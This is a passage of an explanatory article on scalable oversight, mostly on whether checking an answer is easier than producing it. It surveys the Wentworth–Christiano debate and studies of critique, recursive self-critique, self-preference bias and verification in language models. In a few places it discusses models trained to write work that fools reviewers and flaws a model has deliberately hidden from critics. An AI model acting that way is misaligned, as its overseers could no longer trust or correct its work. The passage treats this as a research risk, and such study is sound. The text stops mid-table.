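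Asking again doesn't help if the checker doesn't notice that something is unclear. Wentworth argued that checking is hard when someone may be trying to deceive the checker, who then has to be ready for any trick. He wrote that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

Christiano accepted that verifying arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a weakness anywhere in the code and the defender has to check all of it. But he said that confirming a correct report of a security hole is usually easy, and that people would use AI in oversight this way, with the AI reporting problems for them to confirm. He asked for an example of a hole that people would struggle to recognise even after someone had pointed it out. He had looked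 at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He mentioned juries, whose unreliability suggests that jurors can fail to recognize a real hole in one lawyer's case when another lawyer points it out. In software, though, people can settle doubts about a reported vulnerability by carrying out the attack. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for code and weaker for fields where nobody can run such a test.

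### When a critic finds nothing

One valid critique is enough to show that an answer has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible flaw. If a critic reports nothing, the answer may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

How reassuring silence is depends on how often the critic finds real flaws. Suppose that 30% of answers have a serious flaw, that the critic finds it in 60% of these, and that people discard all false reports. The critic then misses a flaw in 12% of all answers, and another 70% have no flaw to find. If the critic reports nothing valid, the chance that the answer is flawed is

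$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.70} \approx 15\%$$

Silence has halved the risk. If the critic found 90% of serious flaws, the risk would fall to about 4%.

The percentage of flaws a critic catches is hard to know in practice, because nobody can count the flaws everyone has missed. Running the same critic again may not help much, since it is likely to overlook the same things. The percentage could also be far lower for flaws a model has deliberately hidden than for ordinary mistakes.

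Fixing each reported flaw and asking the critic for another doesn't solve this, because the process still ends when the critic finds nothing. A formal proof that a program does what it should would be better, since a computer can check the proof. But a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) objects that writing an exact formal description of what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. The proof also doesn't cover requirements that people forgot to include in the description.

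### Computation, facts and taste

Of the three sources of gaps that Davidson and colleagues distinguish, complexity theory covers only computation, not facts or taste.

The gap in 3-SAT is computational, because the puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it. A model can make up for a lack of skill by trying more answers, and Saunders and colleagues note that best-of-N sampling with a discriminator can close this kind of gap. Critiques are also easy to check. In the paper's example, the model had set *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true. The critique named a clause that required *a* or *f* to be true or *g* to be false, so a reader could check it by looking up three values.

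Facts are different because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing one. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra" as the right answer, but a checker who never learned the fact can't. One example in the discussion under Wentworth's post is a paper on the role of the protein FoxO in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is right. A useful critique would have to point to outside evidence, such as a failed attempt to repeat the study.

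In matters of taste, a critique can be accurate without settling whether the work is good. A critic may help by pointing out that a novel's plot depends on a coincidence, and the reader can confirm that it does, but readers may reasonably disagree about whether this makes the novel worse.

People can also misjudge things they use every day. Wentworth expects most objects in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, to be worse than they need to be in ways he hasn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults buyers don't see. Wentworth believes that Christiano considers checking generally easy, and that this explains most of their disagreement about AI.

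Other participants thought that this misrepresented Christiano. Checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. Someone who can't spot the faults in a refrigerator, for example, would do far worse at building one. Checking only needs to be easier than producing when someone is buying a refrigerator, but when one missed flaw could be disastrous, people also need to know that they can check the work well enough.

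### Judging alignment proposals

Leike's plan for alignment research depends on checking being easier than producing. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022), he proposed building an AI system that helps researchers find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. People would have to judge whether the system's proposals were good.

In the discussion below the post, Wentworth objected that a system trained to write proposals that look promising to reviewers would also learn to write ones that fool them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Wentworth concluded that evaluation isn't easier than generation when this effect is the main problem.

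Christiano replied that it depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that the fields where checking is much easier all have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. According to Christiano, good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

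Wentworth then asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, but only a tiny fraction of these would be good, because being good is a further demanding condition. In another participant's illustration, 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so a promising document chosen at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Selecting more strictly for appearance wouldn't help. The same participant guessed that the number of persuasive documents would fall with longer study, perhaps from 2³⁰⁰ for the quick judgements used in training to 2¹⁵⁰ for an expert with five years to think, but bad documents would still far outnumber good ones.

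Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to people. It would imply that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but wrong, and he considered this only partly true. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is quick, but thought that good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own thinking and so have reason to trust the process behind a proposal, while an AI's actual reasoning might be very different from the explanation it gives.

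The counting argument is weaker than its numbers suggest, because no author picks at random from all promising documents. The count doesn't measure how strongly training pushes a model towards real quality and how strongly towards the appearance of quality, which is what matters. Christiano found it obviously wrong that evaluation could be no easier than generation however good the evaluator is, short of near perfection, and Wentworth called this a crux of their disagreement.

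Participants also disagreed about what the history of cryptography shows. One argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. This participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good cipher, and nobody has yet proved AES secure. The reply was that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. Both can be true, since a field may need decades to learn what to look for before it can judge each new design fairly quickly, and alignment research may still be in those early decades.

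Leike's position was more cautious than the slogan that evaluation is easier than generation. He distinguished a strong claim, that unaided people can reject every bad alignment proposal, from a weaker one, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. Missing some good proposals would matter less than accepting bad ones, because the system could generate more. If the strong claim were true, ordinary RLHF should be enough for his plan. He thought that claim was probably false but was optimistic about the weaker one. William Saunders, another co-author of the 2022 critique paper, agreed that AI assistance might keep people from being fooled, but said it was an open question how well this would work and how soon models would learn to exploit it.

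A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, divides the problem by type of research. It is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and proposes using a large amount of this work to help make the rest safe to automate. Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to conceptual research, which can't be tested by either method.

### Critiquing a critique

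If people can't judge an answer or a critique of it, they might still be able to judge a critique of the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of critique makes the task easier. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions in each of five subjects.

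Some participants answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. Still others saw the question, both answers and two critiques, then gave an answer. Because the later steps involve more total effort, Wen and colleagues also compared them with majority votes among answers or critiques that took about the same effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

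| Subject | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

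Accuracy rose at every step, and in most subjects people also needed less time. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for a direct answer to 10.3 for a critique of critiques. But much of the improvement in accuracy came from the extra effort. Critiquing the critiques was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average than a vote among critiques, a difference of one question out of 64. Wen and colleagues tried a third level of critique in two subjects. In English reading, it was about 4 points more accurate than either a vote among simple critiques or a vote among critiques of critiques. In mathematics, the gains over these votes were 5.5 and 2.6 points respectively.

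The experiment also doesn't isolate the ability to judge a critique. Participants at every level could see the original question and were scored on whether they answered it correctly. Someone who ignored the critiques and solved the problem using the earlier answers would have counted as a successful critic of critiques.

In a further test, the same people judged answers and critiques by two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics and English questions. Working alone, people got 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English ones right, fewer than either model did. After reading the larger model's answers, they got 69% and 67% right. Across both subjects, both models and all levels of critique, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons.

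However, more levels did not reliably help. In three of the four combinations of model and subject, people did worse at the third level than at the second. In the fourth, English with the larger model, accuracy fell from 67% to 64% at the second level, then rose to 72% at the third. Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so people never saw the questions the AI consistently got wrong, where oversight would matter most.

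AI models did poorly when they did all the critiquing themselves. Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, was tested on questions it often got wrong. When it saw one right and one wrong answer, it chose the right one only 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it found the correct answer 1.1% of the time. Having the model critique its own critiques hardly changed either figure. Wen and colleagues concluded that models would need training specifically in critique before they could do this well.

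## How self-critique changes with model size

Larger models are usually better critics, but their own answers are also harder to critique because they contain fewer flaws, and the ones that remain tend to be subtler. Whether larger models catch a larger share of their own flaws depends on whether their critiques improve faster than their answers.

The invented figures below illustrate how self-critique can change with model size. Each flawed answer has one flaw, either obvious or subtle. All three large models are better than the small one at critiquing answers with either kind of flaw.

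| Model | Flawed answers per 1,000 | Share of flaws that are obvious | Obvious flaws caught | Subtle flaws caught | All flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Large A | 500 | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Large B | 500 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Large C | 500 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 32% |

B and C are equally skilled critics, and C catches a smaller share of the flaws in its own answers only because they are subtler. C misses 340 flaws and the small model misses 400, but 320 of C's missed flaws are subtle, compared with 144 of the small model's. If people also overlook subtle flaws, they may be worse off with C, even though it writes better answers and better critiques.

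### The first measurements

Saunders and colleagues measured both effects in 2022, using summaries. Because their five models had been trained on different data, the researchers ranked them by how well each predicted the human-written training examples, not by number of parameters. The share of summaries in which contractors could find no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best.

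Saunders and colleagues also tested critics of each size on summaries from models of each size. Summaries from larger models were harder to critique, even when they counted only summaries in which contractors had found a flaw. But critics improved with size faster than the summaries became harder to critique, so larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries, as with model A in the table. The CD gap still stayed flat.

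The pattern was less clear on the synthetic tasks. Saunders and colleagues warned that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and that it might disappear if developers used reinforcement learning to train models both to answer and to critique. Their models were trained only to imitate human examples. Since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, the 2022 result is weak evidence about current models.

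A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CriticBench from school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that invite common misconceptions. They generated 780,000 answers with five sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and selected 3,000. They chose wrong answers that a critic was likely to mistake for correct ones, such as the most common wrong answer to a mathematics problem, or a program that passed most of its tests. They also favoured questions on which the models' answers were split between right and wrong.

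In one example, a customer buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a two-for-one offer and a $2 coupon. The largest PaLM 2 model counted the price of both packs and answered 75 cents per razor. Its critique of this answer stated that the second pack was free and gave the correct price of 25 cents. Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict that followed each critique, so strictly speaking, their results measure discrimination.

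Small and medium-sized models did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM 2 did clearly better on mathematics and misconceptions, but reached only 54% on code. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that critique emerges only in large models. But the test cases may have exaggerated the effect, because the wrong answers were picked for being convincing. A model that catches ordinary mistakes could still score near 50% on them.

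Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, whose errors were probably more obvious. Judging their own answers was harder. Self-critique improved with size in mathematics but stayed near chance on questions about misconceptions. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in mathematics mostly come from slips, which a model can catch on review, while wrong answers about misconceptions come from false beliefs that the model still holds when it critiques its answer.

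Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, blame such poor results on simple prompts and a lack of training in critique. The lack of training seems the more likely cause here, because Luo and colleagues asked for an analysis before the verdict.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Newer experiments confirm that errors from stronger models are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare the generators fairly, they measured error detection on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, as did reasoning models.

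Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake, so the solution reads well even though it is wrong.

On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), and on hard questions in the other two areas it barely improved. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors.

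### Self-critique against critique of other models

A strong model may judge its own answers poorly only because its errors are hard for any judge to catch. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Qwen3), and answers from other families. Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, it measured how much more accurate the answers became when a system kept only the ones the judge accepted.

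Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems did not benefit more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training and found that the training reduced the benefit of self-checking and increased the benefit of checking other families' answers.

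Some of this may be because reasoning models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked its answer once already, so a second check is less likely to find any remaining error. This would also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models without reasoning training, found that the benefit of self-checking grew with pre-training compute.

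Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the judges' own. However, a strong model's own errors are subtler than the average error from other families, which include many weaker models. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of an error's difficulty from the effect of which model made it.

The same problem affects *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in reasoning about sound recordings. Most of the stronger critics were worse at finding mistakes in their own reasoning than in other models'. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own. To isolate self-blindness, a researcher would have to compare each critic with an equally skilled critic from another family on the same answers.

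A test on creative writing favoured the larger model. Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models each pick the best of several stories it had written. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from this than the 4-billion-parameter one, however many stories they had to choose from. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Lu and colleagues, who used questions with definite answers. The larger model may be a better judge of stories, or its stories may vary more in quality, which leaves more to gain from choosing. The comparison covers only two sizes of Qwen3, and neither model wrote a critique.

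A separate critic can be smaller than the model it helps. In *RefCritic* (2025), a trained critic with 14 billion parameters raised the accuracy of QwQ, a larger reasoning model, on a 2025 mathematics competition. The gain was 1.5 percentage points over a majority vote among 32 answers, and 1.1 points over QwQ's own critiques. The competition has only 30 problems, so each gain is less than half a problem. Other large models also gained little or nothing from critiquing themselves. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of a model with 72 billion, though less than it improved those of smaller models.

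### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may accept its own mistakes because it is biased towards its own answers or because it is wrong about the question. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using questions with known answers. Each of eleven models chose between one of its own answers and another model's, without being told which was its own.

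Better problem solvers were also better judges. They chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with another model's on mathematics problems that only one of them had solved. When it chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases. Larger models were generally more prone to this error, although they gave fewer wrong answers. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the error.

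The 86% does not show that the model favors an answer because it wrote it. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept that answer whether it is their own or a stranger's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a control group to account for judges that are bad at a question. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the judges' apparent bias toward their own answers exceeded the control baseline. Some bias remained in translation, instruction following and questions about language understanding.

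Author labels also seem to have little effect. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored cybersecurity plans after the researchers had shuffled the author labels. ChatGPT and Claude gave slightly higher scores on average to plans labelled with their own names, but the average change across all four judges was zero. The experiment tested only the labels, so a model could still favour its own writing style.

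There is better evidence that a model treats an error differently when it appears in its own reply. Among models without reasoning training, the blind spot Tsui measured with planted errors was about as large in big models as in small ones. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own replies than from errors elsewhere.

### Thinking time and training

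Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, so the effect of reasoning can be compared with the effect of model size. The table shows how often they reached the right answer after Tsui planted an error in their replies.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 88% |

Thinking helped the smallest of these models far more than a 17-fold increase in parameters would have. The habit of reviewing earlier reasoning also seems easy to teach. Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after a researcher plants an arithmetic error in their reasoning. Strengthening a pattern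 of internal activity linked to this recovery made the models better at detecting their mistakes.

Training also matters more than size when the flaw is in the user's request. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle images and text point out such flaws without being asked. Qwen3-VL scored 38.7 with 8 billion parameters and 47.4 with 235 billion. Models in the same family differed by less than 10 points, while models from different families could differ by more than 30. In its work on CriticGPT, OpenAI similarly estimated that training in critique had about the same effect as using 30 times as much pre-training computation.

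More thinking helps only up to a point. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot faulty citations under different limits on output length. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 used all of them on reasoning. It recovered its full ability at about 4,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with a higher limit, although the cost of checking 100 citations rose from $1.34 to $2.62.

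Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with more frequent detection of faulty premises in RPCBench's recommendation requests, up to a plateau. Critique quality peaked at a medium reasoning length and then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, since models may think longer about requests that are harder to critique.

In 27% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer did not mention it. A user who saw only the answer would not have learned of the problem.

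## Which a model learns first, to recognise a right answer or to give one

Comparing finished models doesn't show which ability appeared first during training. If models learn to recognise right answers before they can give them, then at some stage a model judges answers better than it produces them, even though nobody trained it to. The clearest evidence comes from tests on simple facts, because researchers can control what the training data contains about them.

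### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody can count how often a real fact appeared in a large model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They had an AI model write ten different sentences expressing each fact, then trained eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. These were a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

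During training, the researchers tested separately whether a model could name the cure, accept the right cure, and reject a wrong one. The training text contained only statements, so the models never practised the test questions. Each verification question came in two wordings, asking whether the answer was correct or whether it was incorrect, so a model gained nothing by always replying "true". The researchers also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that the models had learned the fact and weren't just accepting a familiar name.

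In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but hardly ever produce the right one. With more training, the gap between the two usually closed, sooner in the larger models, though in the smaller Phi-4 model it stayed open until the end of training. A developer could easily miss this because the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

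One likely reason is that a verdict takes a single choice between "true" and "false", while an answer takes a whole sequence of correct word pieces. A faint association may be enough for the verdict. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for judges that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. If training doubles the probability of a right answer from one in a trillion to two in a trillion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, the right answer gets the higher score, but the model will still almost never write it. In the paper's experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, but it could not produce a single valid route.

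### When training moves on

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to give the invented answers fell sharply. Their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in models that had been trained longer on the invented facts.

Forgetting of this kind is sometimes only a change in answer style. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its score for exact answers fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores in other subjects held steady. But in a sample of 300 newly wrong answers, 77% were too wordy or in the wrong format, and putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the sample. The invented-fact results are less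 open to this objection, since the grader only checked whether the right name appeared in the final answer. Training can also weaken recognition. The same medical training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, from 64.8 to 49.0.

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and trained the models on the rewritten sentences. The models switched to the new answers and almost stopped giving the old ones, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both old and new. The training sentences never stated that the old answers were now wrong, and real news often doesn't either. Used as a critic, such a model would accept an outdated answer even though it would give the current one when asked.

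### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outside researchers can't control what commercial models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues chose real facts that get different amounts of coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. To make wrong statements, they changed an index value by up to 2%, a score by up to ten points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

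The results fell into three regimes. With little coverage, the models could neither give nor recognise the right value. With more, they could recognise it but often not give it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Recent events tended to be in a later regime than old ones. Share prices reached the third regime earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it separately checked a right score and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

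The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact.

| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap between verification and generation is wider in smaller models. This is misleading for GPT 5.4 nano. Its average verification score is 39 points above its generation score, compared with 28 for the full GPT 5.4, but its judgements were less accurate than chance, and it refused many of the questions that asked it for an answer.

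More reasoning did not help the models give right answers. It made GPT 5.4 mini agree more often, so that it accepted 91% of right answers but rejected only 43% of wrong ones. By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored but can't immediately produce. Perhaps a model can recall a name by thinking of related ideas, but little that it knows about a basketball game would lead it to the exact score.

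Recognition can also be imprecise. In another test, on the American song charts, models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. How far verification seems to be ahead of generation therefore depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. The trend over time within each kind of fact is better evidence than the comparison between kinds, which is rough because nobody measured the coverage and a lottery draw has more numbers to get right than a share index.

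For simple facts, models learn to recognise a right answer before they can give one under ordinary training. Nobody in these experiments trained for that order or tried to maintain it, and answering usually caught up once a model had seen a fact often enough. The controlled experiments also used short, clear statements to teach facts to models that could already answer questions, so they don't establish what happens when a model first learns from ordinary text.

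Writing a critique also requires much more than accepting a true statement. If an answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the obvious critique is that the capital is Canberra, and the critic has to recall that name to write it. A model may therefore learn to critique factual errors when it learns to give right answers, not when it learns to recognise them. The experiments did not test this.

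### A test that found no gap for facts

Song and colleagues expected factual questions to be an exception to the rule that checking an answer is easier than giving one, because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. They tested four sizes of Qwen-2 on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Letting the models filter their own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size.

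Davidson and colleagues suggest that these facts were so well covered that the gap had already closed. This can't be the whole explanation, since even the largest model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The difference in method probably matters more. A filter can't select a right answer that the model never writes, and the wrong answers it has to reject are ones the model itself was likely to produce.

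Models know some answers that they never write. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues found cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that models could also pick out answers they couldn't recall when a question reversed a fact they had learned, such as asking which book an author wrote after the model had learned who wrote the book. So a model may be good at checking a fact that a user brings to it and still gain nothing from self-critique, in which it checks its own answers.

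### The order in reasoning and code

The closest evidence about critique itself comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), which tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2 models, saved at different points while the models were learning to predict text. The researchers gave each snapshot one of its own wrong answers, followed by the word "Wait," and recorded whether its continuation pointed out an error and whether it reached the right answer. On one task, which was to find an input that makes a short program return a given output, the models began to point out their errors much earlier in training than they began to correct them.

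This fits the idea that critique comes first, but the test favoured that result. Every answer in it was wrong, so a model that had only learned to admit a mistake after "Wait" would have seemed to notice errors. Including correct answers would have revealed when a model did this, because it would have called them wrong too. The test also used only questions that every snapshot of a given model size had failed, which made corrections rare.

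Models don't always learn to check answers early on reasoning tasks. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models small sudoku puzzles. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from judging their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles in one attempt, and filtering its attempts by its own judgments raised this by 17 percentage points. Checking a sudoku evidently takes more reasoning ability than the smaller models had. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in their training text but few checked sudokus.

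Later training can also improve a model's generation without improving its judgement as much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. Accuracy at judging was 0.4 points higher than before training in the smallest model, 4.6 lower in the middle one and 4.4 higher in the largest.

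An early lead in judgement may even disappear because developers use it for training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own answers, keeping only those the models had judged correct. Generation improved, but within two or three rounds the gap between judgement and generation was close to zero. The models' answers had also become more alike, which left less to choose between, so the models had not necessarily become worse judges. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes this process mathematically. It assumes that the solver improves faster than the verifier, and derives that the solver ends up better if the verifier starts with a larger lead.

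### Models that produce better than they judge

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models, unlike people, learn to produce good work more effectively than they learn to understand it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right one from a list. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

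West and colleagues compare models with people. They expect a model that writes as well as a person to judge worse than that person. This doesn't mean that judging is harder for the model than writing, so their claim doesn't contradict the results on facts.

The models were also from 2023. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can answer as people in the past would have, offered models their own poor answers alongside the right one. All the reasoning models rejected their own wrong answers. The paper suggests that imitating the past may be unusually hard to do and easy to judge, or that reasoning models have changed the balance between giving a right answer and recognising one. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than spotting an error in a single answer.

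A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* (2025) tested judge models on science, mathematics and general knowledge problems that they could solve themselves. A judge with 7 billion parameters chose the wrong one of two answers on 35% of these problems, and one with 32 billion did so on 24%. Guessing would give 50%. But *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judged other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves.

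In code, models struggle mostly with rejecting wrong answers. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases, which pair a program's input with the output it should give. QwQ-32B recognised up to 90% of the official test cases as correct. But when models judged their own test cases, they mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

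## What training one ability does to the other

Models often learn to recognise a right answer before they can give one, but in the experiments on facts this lead usually disappeared as training went on. To keep critique ahead, developers would need training that improves critique more than generation.

Comparing a model's critiques before and after training can't show whether they have found one. Better problem solvers are usually better critics, so almost any training may improve critique simply by making the model more capable. The right comparison is with other models that answer questions equally well. Let $c(g)$ be the critique skill that models with generation skill $g$ usually have. If training leaves a model with generation skill $g'$ and critique skill $c'$, its critique is ahead by

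$$\text{lead} = c' - c(g')$$

Suppose models that solve 40% of problems usually catch 50% of flaws, and models that solve 50% usually catch 60%. Suppose also that critique training takes a model from solving 40% and catching 50% to solving 50% and catching 63%. The model catches 13 points more of the flaws, but 10 of those points are the usual difference between models with these two solve rates. Only the other 3 count as critique moving ahead of generation.

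### The ideal experiment

To measure this lead, researchers could make four copies of one model. One copy would get no further training, one would practise only answering, one would practise only critique, and one would practise both. The three trained copies would get the same questions and the same amount of computation. Testing all four copies on both abilities would give eight scores.

The generation-only copy would show how well a model usually critiques. If the researchers saved it at several points during training, they could pick the version that solves problems as well as the critique-only copy and compare the two as critics. They would have to check whether the flaws each copy reports are real, and include correct answers to see how often each copy reports a flaw that isn't there.

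Many studies use a simpler design, in which a critic learns to help a separate generator that never changes. But the critic is also a language model, and its training may have made it better at answering questions itself.

### Training on answers, critiques or both

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They used about 16,000 mathematics problems and five open models. They first taught each model the format of a critique by training it to imitate 1,339 examples from GPT-5. They then trained one copy of each model to answer problems, with a reward of 1 for each right answer. They trained another copy to critique a fixed set of answers, half of them right, with a reward of 0.7 for each critique that ended in the right verdict.

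A third copy did both. It wrote five answers to each question. If some were right and some wrong, the system stored one right answer and one wrong one. The copy later wrote five critiques of a stored answer. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Solved before | Solved, critique only | Solved, generation only | Solved, both | Right verdicts, critique only | Right verdicts, both |
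|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
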